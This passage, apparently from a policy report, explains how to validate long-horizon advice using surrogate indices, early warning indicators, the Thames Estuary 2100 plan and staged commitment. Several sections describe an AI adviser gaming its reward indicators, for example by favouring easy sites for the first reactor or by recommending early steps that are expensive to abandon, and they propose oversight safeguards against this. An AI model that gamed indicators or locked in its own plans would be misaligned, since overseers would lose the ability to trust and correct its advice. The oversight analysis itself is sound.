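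The reviewer of the electricity plan can rank indicators in a similar way, by how far each is expected to move confidence. One simple measure squares the change in confidence under each answer, weights it by the chance of that answer, and adds the results. For the delay, this gives 0.28 × 0.45² + 0.72 × 0.175², or about 0.079, which is also the expected improvement in the Brier score. Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance that the safety regulator will withdraw its approval of the reactor design, which would lower confidence to 10 per cent. That indicator scores only 0.011. A withdrawal would be far more serious than a delay, but it probably won't happen, and its absence raises confidence only to 72 per cent.

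Such a ranking measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. The institute's result rests on eight people's opinions about an outcome in 2100, so nobody can yet check whether the tree questions were better guides. The method is still useful for settling disputes in advance. If supporters and critics of the reactor plan both write down how a delay would change their confidence, neither side can easily dismiss a delay in 2030.

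### Combining early measures in a surrogate index

Where researchers have data on past cases, they can estimate the link between early and late results instead of asking for opinions. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. This requires data from an experiment that recorded who got the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, as well as older records of similar people that include the same early measures and the late outcome.

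Let Y be the late outcome, S the early measures and X the facts known before treatment, such as age. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the older records, of people with given values of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is the average index among treated people minus the average among untreated people. With two early measures and a straight-line relationship, this becomes

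τ = γ₁ΔS₁ + γ₂ΔS₂

where each ΔS is the treatment's effect on an early measure and each γ is that measure's weight in predicting the late outcome. Suppose a training course raises employment after one year by 10 percentage points and quarterly earnings by $200. In the older records, each extra point of early employment goes with 0.4 points of later employment, and each extra $100 of earnings with 0.5 points. The predicted long-term effect is 10 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5, or 5 points.

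The estimate is correct only under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** treated and untreated people were alike to begin with, apart from differences the researchers have adjusted for. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome, which is Prentice's criterion applied to several measures at once.
- **Comparability:** people with the same early measures and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the experiment and in the older records.

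Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because a treatment may work in several ways. A school programme might raise later wages through mathematics, language and social skills, so test scores in mathematics alone would miss part of its effect. But extra measures don't help if something unmeasured affects both the early and late results. People with more free time, for example, may use an app more both this week and next year, even if using it this week doesn't make them more likely to keep using it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to solve this problem.

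### The test on California's job-training trial

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that California ran in the 1980s to help welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were not, and researchers followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and estimated the link between early and late results from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had received the programme there.

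The actual effect in Riverside was a 6.4 percentage point rise in employment, averaged over all 36 quarters. The table compares two ways of estimating it from early data. One is to assume that the average effect so far will continue, and the other is to use the surrogate index, which combines employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
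|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the average effect so far was nearly twice as large. For quarterly earnings, the index gave an effect of $239 at that point, close to the actual $249. Early results could also mislead people comparing programmes. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* found that Riverside's stronger effects tended to shrink over the nine years, so its early lead over Alameda and Los Angeles overstated its lasting advantage.

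The test was easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. An effect of 11.7 points over six of the 36 quarters accounts for about 2 of the 6.4 points. A reviewer at the time also couldn't have known that six quarters would be enough, and after one quarter the index would have made a good programme look nearly useless.

Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions because they had the later data. Once they had six quarters of early results, knowing who had been in the programme added little to predictions of employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had average employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. If this gap was the same size for treated and untreated people, it would cancel out when comparing the two groups, which may explain why the estimate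 was still accurate.

The result also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without assuming comparability, the range was from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. A planner who doubted either assumption could not have told from the data whether the programme helped or harmed people.

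### Results from other long-running trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The trials covered programmes such as cash grants, psychotherapy and treatment for worms, and lasted from 5 to 20 years. On average, the index underestimated long-term effects by about 0.05 standard deviations, about half the average effect of 0.105. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked.

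The researchers estimated the link between early indicators and late outcomes from each trial's own untreated group, so the people were as comparable as possible. An index that predicted late outcomes more accurately in that group was not noticeably less biased. Complete response, an early indicator in breast cancer, failed in the same way.

Bernard and colleagues propose treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound, but that advice may not apply elsewhere. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio company Pandora, methods that estimated long-term effects without the random assignment were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, cites this result.

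The experts considered reversals rare, and thought that the short-term effect on the outcome itself was often hard to beat as a guide to the long-term effect. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that early results usually indicate the right direction over two months, but GAIN shows that the estimated size of an effect can be very wrong. A government needs a reliable estimate of size to choose between plans that differ by $10 billion.

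Early effects sometimes reverse. Facebook weakened the rules that kept low-quality posts out of some users' feeds, and after a month those users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but had recovered and increased after three months. If YouTube had relied on the three-week result, it would have abandoned a change that worked.

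Education trials show how quickly effects can fade. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) examined 87 trials and found that about 46 per cent of an early effect on children's skills remained six to twelve months after a programme ended. Of 199 early effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, only 37 had not shrunk within a year. Features such as the children's age and the programme's length explained little of why some effects lasted and others faded.

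Yet some programmes whose early effects faded still improved people's lives as adults. In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues compared the early and adult effects of 29 programmes and found "some, but not very strong, correspondence". In preliminary figures from a conference abstract by Hart and colleagues, the average adult effect was 0.11 standard deviations, but programmes with larger early effects did not have significantly larger adult effects. Early test scores would have given a planner little help in predicting which of these programmes would benefit people most as adults.

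### When the adviser gains from a good reading

These links between early indicators and later outcomes all come from cases in which nobody designed the treatment to improve the indicator. Training an AI adviser to improve the indicator, or paying it for doing so, changes that. Suppose a developer has the adviser write thousands of plans, estimates each plan's results after five years and rewards the plans with the best estimates. Training then strengthens whatever improves those estimates, including tricks that don't lower the cost of power in 2055, even if the adviser doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

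Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model on short-term outcomes that its forecasts did not influence. An adviser that writes a national plan can influence the indicator used to judge its advice. If the indicator is whether the first of ten reactors opens on time, the adviser might recommend the easiest site and the most experienced workers for that reactor, leaving the difficult sites and new workers for the other nine. The first reactor would open on time, but the programme could still run far over budget.

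Such a plan makes the indicator less informative. If the delay now appears in only 20 per cent of unsound plans instead of 70 per cent, seeing no delay should raise a reviewer's confidence that the plan is sound from 70 to about 72 per cent. A reviewer who still used the old rate would be 87.5 per cent confident.

People have exploited indicators in the same way. One expert at the workshop described platforms that find a link between use of an app after seven days and use after sixty, then send users a notification every seven days. Seven-day use rises, but its link to sixty-day use no longer holds. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict sales, but an advertiser can also get clicks with a misleading headline. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would expose some of the misleading advertisements.

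Using several indicators can protect the electricity plan in a similar way. An adviser that speeds up the first reactor by moving workers from the second would look worse if the government also tracked the second. But more indicators give little protection against harm that arrives after all of them have been measured. For example, a plan might improve every indicator by postponing maintenance and safety costs until after 2031.

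The government could also keep some indicators secret. Somebody outside the project, such as the national audit office, would have to hold a dated copy so that officials couldn't later pick whichever measures suited them. But voters and parliament can't scrutinise a test they don't know about. A capable adviser may also guess the hidden measures from the data the government collects, and an indicator stops being secret once officials act on it.

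Someone other than the adviser and its supplier should choose the indicators and take the measurements. Otherwise the adviser could propose measures on which its plan was sure to do well. An independent reviewer may know less about reactors, though, and may ask the same AI model for suggestions. It helps to include measures that the adviser can hardly affect, such as storage prices abroad. The government can also pay the adviser for accurate forecasts of an indicator rather than for good readings, but the adviser might then favour a plan whose results are easy to predict.

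### Too few past cases

Online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses many past experiments to build an index for a new one. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, also uses a collection of experiments. But many platforms have too few long experiments to estimate the link between early indicators and long-term outcomes well. An index learned only from experiments needs at least as many experiments as it has components, and the workshop experts generally agreed that it works well only for experiments of the same kind.

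By that rule, an index of five early measures for national electricity plans would need at least five randomised comparisons, each lasting about thirty years, and no government has run one. Records of past reactor programmes can show whether those with early delays cost more in the end, but not how they would have compared with the plans their governments rejected. Governments may also have cancelled the worst programmes before anyone knew their final cost, just as platforms stop their worst experiments early. And programmes from the 1970s had different reactor designs, safety rules and competitors from today's.

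The figures of 70 and 10 per cent in the electricity example are therefore judgements. Even if seven of ten unsound programmes on record had early delays, the true rate for unsound programmes could plausibly be from 35 to 93 per cent. If one of ten sound programmes also had an early delay, the true rate for sound programmes could be as high as 45 per cent. If the rates were in fact 35 per cent for unsound programmes and 45 per cent for sound ones, an early delay would be no reason to lose confidence in the plan.

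The reviewer can improve on this by dividing the long link into shorter ones. Records from hundreds of finished reactors could show how well an early delay predicts final building cost, and engineers can calculate how building cost affects the price of power. Storage prices abroad provide evidence about the rejected plan. The reviewer still has to judge how these pieces combine over thirty years. Before the first reading arrives, the reviewer should record a range for each warning rate and the reasons for it.

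## Acting on advice that is only partly validated

The government has to decide on the reactor plan in 2026, although the reviewer can only estimate some of the important figures and cannot test others. The reviewer now has to put the evidence into one record so the minister can see how far to rely on the advice and for which decisions.

### One record for the whole review

The table shows a short version of the record for the electricity plan, with invented findings where the example needs them.

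| Part of the record | Entry | Meaning for the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Reactors cost $8 billion each and storage $200 per kilowatt-hour. The advice reverses above $9 billion or below $160. | These two costs matter most |
| Prior expectations | About a third of past energy and technology forecasts came true near the predicted date | Don't rely on the opening dates |
| Hindcast | The model's forecasts of reactor costs were typically wrong by 25 per cent, in either direction | The likely error is $20 billion, twice the plan's advantage |
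| Checks on the day | The adviser contradicted itself about the chance that the advice will reverse | Use neither figure until an engineer has worked out a better one |
| Early indicators | The first reactor is over a year late at the end of 2030 | Stop and reconsider if this happens |
| Untested | The cost of the rejected plan, the adviser's skill over thirty years, and the value of avoiding three hours of shortage | The first two will stay unknown, and the third is the minister's own choice |

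Each entry in the full record should give the date, the person who did the work and the result that would change the conclusion. The record should also include failed and abandoned tests. If the supplier ran eight hindcasts and submitted only the best, the minister needs to know about the other seven.

The reviewer shouldn't tally the entries as passes and failures, because one wrong cost can outweigh every other result. Some entries also overlap. The hindcast and the record of past forecasts may both depend on the reactors that countries built in the 1970s, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

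The hindcast offers one way to reach an overall figure. Suppose the errors in the estimated difference between the plans follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of $20 billion, and the reviewer had no earlier reason to favour either plan. A plan with an estimated advantage of $10 billion then has a 69 per cent chance of being the better one. This is close to the 70 per cent confidence used for the early indicators, but it should be lower if past models usually underestimated the cost of reactors.

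### How much confidence a decision needs

Suppose the solar, wind and storage plan scores 0 points, while a full commitment to reactors scores 100 if the reactor plan is sound and −150 if it isn't. The points are invented, and cover reliability and accidents as well as money. With 70 per cent confidence that the reactor plan is sound, its average score is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or 25 points.

If a plan gains G when it succeeds and loses L when it fails, it is worth choosing only when confidence in its success exceeds L/(G + L). For the reactors this is 150/250, or 60 per cent. If the government could cancel and lose only 50 points, 33 per cent would be enough. If failure meant losing 900 points, the government would need 90 per cent. This calculation quantifies the stricter test that Millner and McDermott want for models used to set policy.

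The reactor plan passes by ten percentage points, which is a small margin for a figure that depends heavily on judgement. The reviewer could reasonably report that the evidence supports paying for site surveys and perhaps ordering a first reactor, but not ordering ten.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Staged commitment means acting on advice in steps, with set points for stopping or changing course. London's flood defences are planned this way. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan to protect the Thames estuary to the end of the century and beyond. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the agency tied each set of works to a measurable threshold and estimated when the estuary would reach it. Planners call this an adaptive pathway.

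The main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that crews close against storm tides. Closing it more than about 50 times a year leaves too little time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would let crews leave the gates open on more high tides. The thresholds come from Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the original deadlines from the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). An "extreme" water level has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

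| Threshold | Works to finish before then | Deadline in 2012 | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme level at Southend passes 5.24 metres | Raise downstream walls by 0.3 or 0.6 metres | 2040 | 2040 |
| Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise upstream walls by 0.5 metres | 2065 | 2050 |
| Extreme level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 metres | 2070 | 2070 |
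| Closures return to 50 a year | Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 metres | 2100 | 2090 |

When projections change, the agency moves the dates but keeps the heights. If the projections change a lot, it can switch to another pathway. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

In its first check, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Environment Agency found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a simulation that better estimates how often crews will have to close the barrier. It accounts for storm surges, river flows, the accuracy of flood forecasts and tides, including tidal cycles that increase closures in some years. Partly because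 of the results, the agency brought forward the deadline for the upstream walls by 15 years, the largest change to any of the plan's dates.

The agency had also preferred two options for the barrier, upgrading it or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. Its later economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it therefore kept every option open but moved the deadline for choosing one from 2050 to 2040. The drawback, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains, is that the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses.

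In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Senior officials said crews were closing it more often than expected. The Greenwich Wire (2026) adds that a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, gives earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. On the record, the agency said only that it was assessing options that include upgrading or replacing the barrier.

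If the officials are right, the review system has reacted too late. If a barrier takes 30 years to build, one chosen in 2040 will be ready in 2070. To have one by 2060, the government must choose by 2030, and to have one by 2050, it should have chosen in 2020. The officials also expect 50 closures a year by 2035. If that is a lasting average, the estuary will reach the threshold for higher upstream walls 15 years before the deadline for building them.

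The plan tied the barrier's replacement to a water level, but the gates may wear out before the water reaches it. The agency monitored closures and the condition of its defences, but the threshold did not include them. For any threshold, a reviewer should check whether the plan could fail in some other way before the threshold is reached.

The number of closures is also an imperfect measure of sea level rise. Crews closed the barrier 50 times in 2013–14, but Carbon Brief reports that 38 of the first 43 closures that year were for river flooding and five were for tides. A wet winter can therefore raise the count even if the sea has not risen. The agency can also reduce the count by changing its rules on when to close the gates.

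Staging meant that the agency did not have to predict in 2012 how high the sea would be in 2100. But it still needs a forecast 30 years ahead for works that take 30 years to build, because it has to start them long before the water reaches the threshold.

### What a warning is worth

The government could order one reactor now and decide on the other nine at the end of 2030. Suppose this costs 10 points more than ordering all ten at once, because the builder charges more for small orders. If the first reactor is over a year late, the government stops and loses 40 points in all. In the table, the warning is again assumed to appear in 70 per cent of unsound plans and 10 per cent of sound ones.

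| Case | Chance | Full commitment | Staged commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, no warning | 63% | 100 | 90 |
| Sound plan, false alarm | 7% | 100 | −40 |
| Unsound plan, warning | 21% | −150 | −40 |
| Unsound plan, no warning | 9% | −150 | −160 |
| Average | | 25 | 31 |

Without false alarms, staging would yield about 40 points. If the warning catches a share h of unsound plans and gives no false alarms, staging averages 15 + 36h points, which beats full commitment only when h is above 28 per cent. If the warning also gives false alarms for 10 per cent of sound plans, it has to catch at least 53 per cent of unsound ones for staging to beat full commitment.

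Staging is a poor choice when the indicator is weak. If the warning appears in 70 per cent of unsound plans but also in more than about 17 per cent of sound ones, the government does better to commit fully than to stop at every warning. The rates for the reactor delay are guesses, and the false-alarm rate could plausibly be well above 17 per cent.

On the same figures, stopping loses 40 points, while continuing gains 90 if the plan is sound and loses 160 if it isn't, so the government should stop only if its confidence after the warning is below 48 per cent. If the rate of false alarms is 10 per cent, confidence falls to 25 per cent and the government should stop. If the rate is 30 per cent, confidence falls only to 50 per cent and the government should continue, having given up 10 points for a warning that didn't change its decision.

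The best choice also depends on the starting confidence. With the rates in the table, the solar plan is best below about 50 per cent, staging is best from there to about 76 per cent, and full commitment is best above that. Two reviewers who start at 60 and 75 per cent can therefore still recommend the same first step.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Supporters and opponents of reactors may never agree on how likely the plan is to be sound. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. They propose robust decision making, which means looking for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures.

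Analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success, and the possible relationships between them. For the electricity plan, these would include orders for reactors, the future price of storage, hours of power shortage, and the effect of price on demand. A computer then calculates how each action turns out in hundreds to millions of possible futures. People look for futures in which a promising action does badly, change the action, and run the calculation again.

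Lempert and his colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy proved robust. They settled on a strategy they named Safety Valve, which sets environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost gets too high. It did well in most futures under four ways of valuing the results. The researchers then tested it against surprises that a group of experts had invented. For the few futures in which it still failed, they set out the bet a government would be making if it adopted the strategy anyway.

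A small version for the electricity plan needs only three options and four futures. The staged option starts with two reactors, costs an extra $4 billion, and gets the remaining four-fifths of the power from whichever plan turns out cheaper.

| Future | All reactors | Solar, wind and storage | Two reactors, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as the adviser expects | 110 | 120 | 114 |
| Reactors cost $12 billion each | 150 | 120 | 130 |
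| Storage costs $100 per kilowatt-hour | 110 | 95 | 102 |
| Storage costs $300 per kilowatt-hour | 110 | 145 | 114 |
| Largest gap from the cheapest option | 30 | 35 | 10 |

In every future considered, the staged option costs more than the cheapest option, but by at most $10 billion. This comparison does not require estimating how likely each future is.

However, the comparison depends on which futures are included, much as it would have depended on the probabilities assigned to them. Without the row in which storage costs $300, the solar plan's largest gap would also be $10 billion, tying it with the staged option. Opponents of the adviser's plan should therefore help to choose the futures. The table also assumes that the government will recognise the cheaper plan when it has to choose. If reactors cost $12 billion and the government kept building them, the staged option would cost $154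 billion, more than any figure in the table.

Lempert and colleagues' evidence for robust decision making comes from a computer model. They did not offer the result as policy advice, because the analysis lacked the necessary detail and public involvement. Nobody will know before 2100 whether Safety Valve would have worked well over the century. The method is most useful for finding what would make a plan fail, and a reviewer can check those weaknesses without trusting the model's totals.

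### When staging is a mistake

Some choices can't be divided. Half a flood barrier, for example, protects nobody. A company may be willing to build a factory for reactor parts only if it has ten orders. A reactor ordered alone would then cost more than a tenth of the price of ten. Its cost would make the other nine look too expensive, but only because the buyer ordered one instead of ten.

Delay can also do more harm than good. Staging was only 6 points better than full commitment in the example, so a delay that did more than 6 points of harm would outweigh that benefit. Delay could raise building prices, add years of burning gas, or lead skilled workers to leave for other countries. Someone who wants to block a plan can call for one more stage at every review, so the reviewer should ask what each extra stage would reveal.

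An adviser can also exploit gradual commitment. Suppose the true cost of the reactor plan is $150 billion and that of the solar plan is $120 billion. The government spends $40 billion on sites, foundations and unfinished reactors, all useless unless the work continues, before it learns the true costs. Finishing the reactors would then cost another $110 billion, while the solar plan would still cost $120 billion. The adviser correctly recommends finishing, but the country pays $30 billion more than if it had chosen solar at the start. An adviser trained to get its plans adopted could learn to recommend early steps that are expensive to abandon, even if it doesn't intend to trap anyone.

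The government can limit this danger by capping what it spends before each review and by having someone other than the adviser design the stages. It should also ask at the start what leaving would cost at each stage. If that cost rises quickly after the first year, a review in the fifth year gives little protection.

Trusting the adviser gradually carries a similar risk. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses a mathematical model of an organisation to argue for giving AI strategists more authority as they demonstrate their effectiveness. That is sensible for decisions with quick results, but an adviser can show that it gives good advice on next year's fuel purchases long before anyone knows how well it plans for 2055. Its authority should therefore grow separately for each kind of decision.

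### Rules for oversight

The government needs to keep every version of the plan and publish what it has changed. The Environment Agency lists the old and new deadlines for the Thames, and its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page explains how to request the 2012 plan. If the advice came from an AI, the government must also keep the file from the original review, because the supplier may withdraw the model.

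At each review, officials should ask the best current model the question twice, first with the documents from 2026 and then with new data added. If the model recommends against the reactor plan even with the old documents, the original reasoning may have been faulty. If it does so only with the new data, the world has probably changed. This comparison is imperfect because a later model's training data will cover events after 2026, which is also a problem when later AI systems are used as graders. Officials shouldn't change course every time a new model gives different advice. Because switching has costs, they should first require a specific reason that an engineer can check.

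Neither the adviser nor its supplier should pay the people who grade the advice or choose the indicators, since that would undo the separation between them. The Thames review partly achieved such a separation. The agency assessed its own plan, but the Met Office, the national weather service, reviewed the findings on sea level, extreme water levels and river flows. An eleven-person advisory group commented on the draft, and nine of its members came from other bodies, including the port authority and a water company.

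Reviewers should also add options that the adviser didn't propose. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models how good results discourage people from looking for such options, so the government should schedule the search in advance.

Finally, the government has to settle who may stop the plan, on what evidence and by what date. Money for the remaining nine reactors might lapse on 31 March 2031 unless parliament renews it, which it could do only after the audit office publishes the first reactor's delay. A lapse is safer than a right to cancel, because ministers can avoid a cancellation by doing nothing. Accelerated drug approval depends on the same willingness to stop. For flood defences the default should be the opposite, since doing nothing is the dangerous course. The government should set money aside for them in advance. Rosanes reports that nobody has yet settled how to pay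 for the £20 billion barrier.

### Handing decisions to AI

All these rules assume that people will keep the final decision. The strongest argument for handing some decisions to AI systems is that they may decide better than people, in which case overruling them would cause avoidable harm. On short-term forecasts, the best systems already match the best people. But nobody has shown that AI systems choose better thirty-year plans than people do, and greater accuracy would not give them the authority to decide how much a country should sacrifice now for people living in 2055.

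In the electricity plan, it is hard to limit AI to tasks, such as driving a car, and leave governing to people, because the adviser does both in one document. It calculates the cost of ten reactors, which is a task, but it also chooses the discount rate and the price of a power cut, which is part of governing. Separating the forecasts from the value judgements lets the government delegate the calculation and make those choices itself.

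A government can also lose control of a decision without formally handing it over. In Gans' model, a strategist whom people find credible needs less formal authority because people follow its recommendations anyway. A minister who signs every plan the adviser writes keeps only formal authority over the decision. The government can test for this by occasionally sending officials a recommendation with a serious error planted in it and counting how often they approve it. Someone must be ready to withdraw the recommendation before anyone acts on it.
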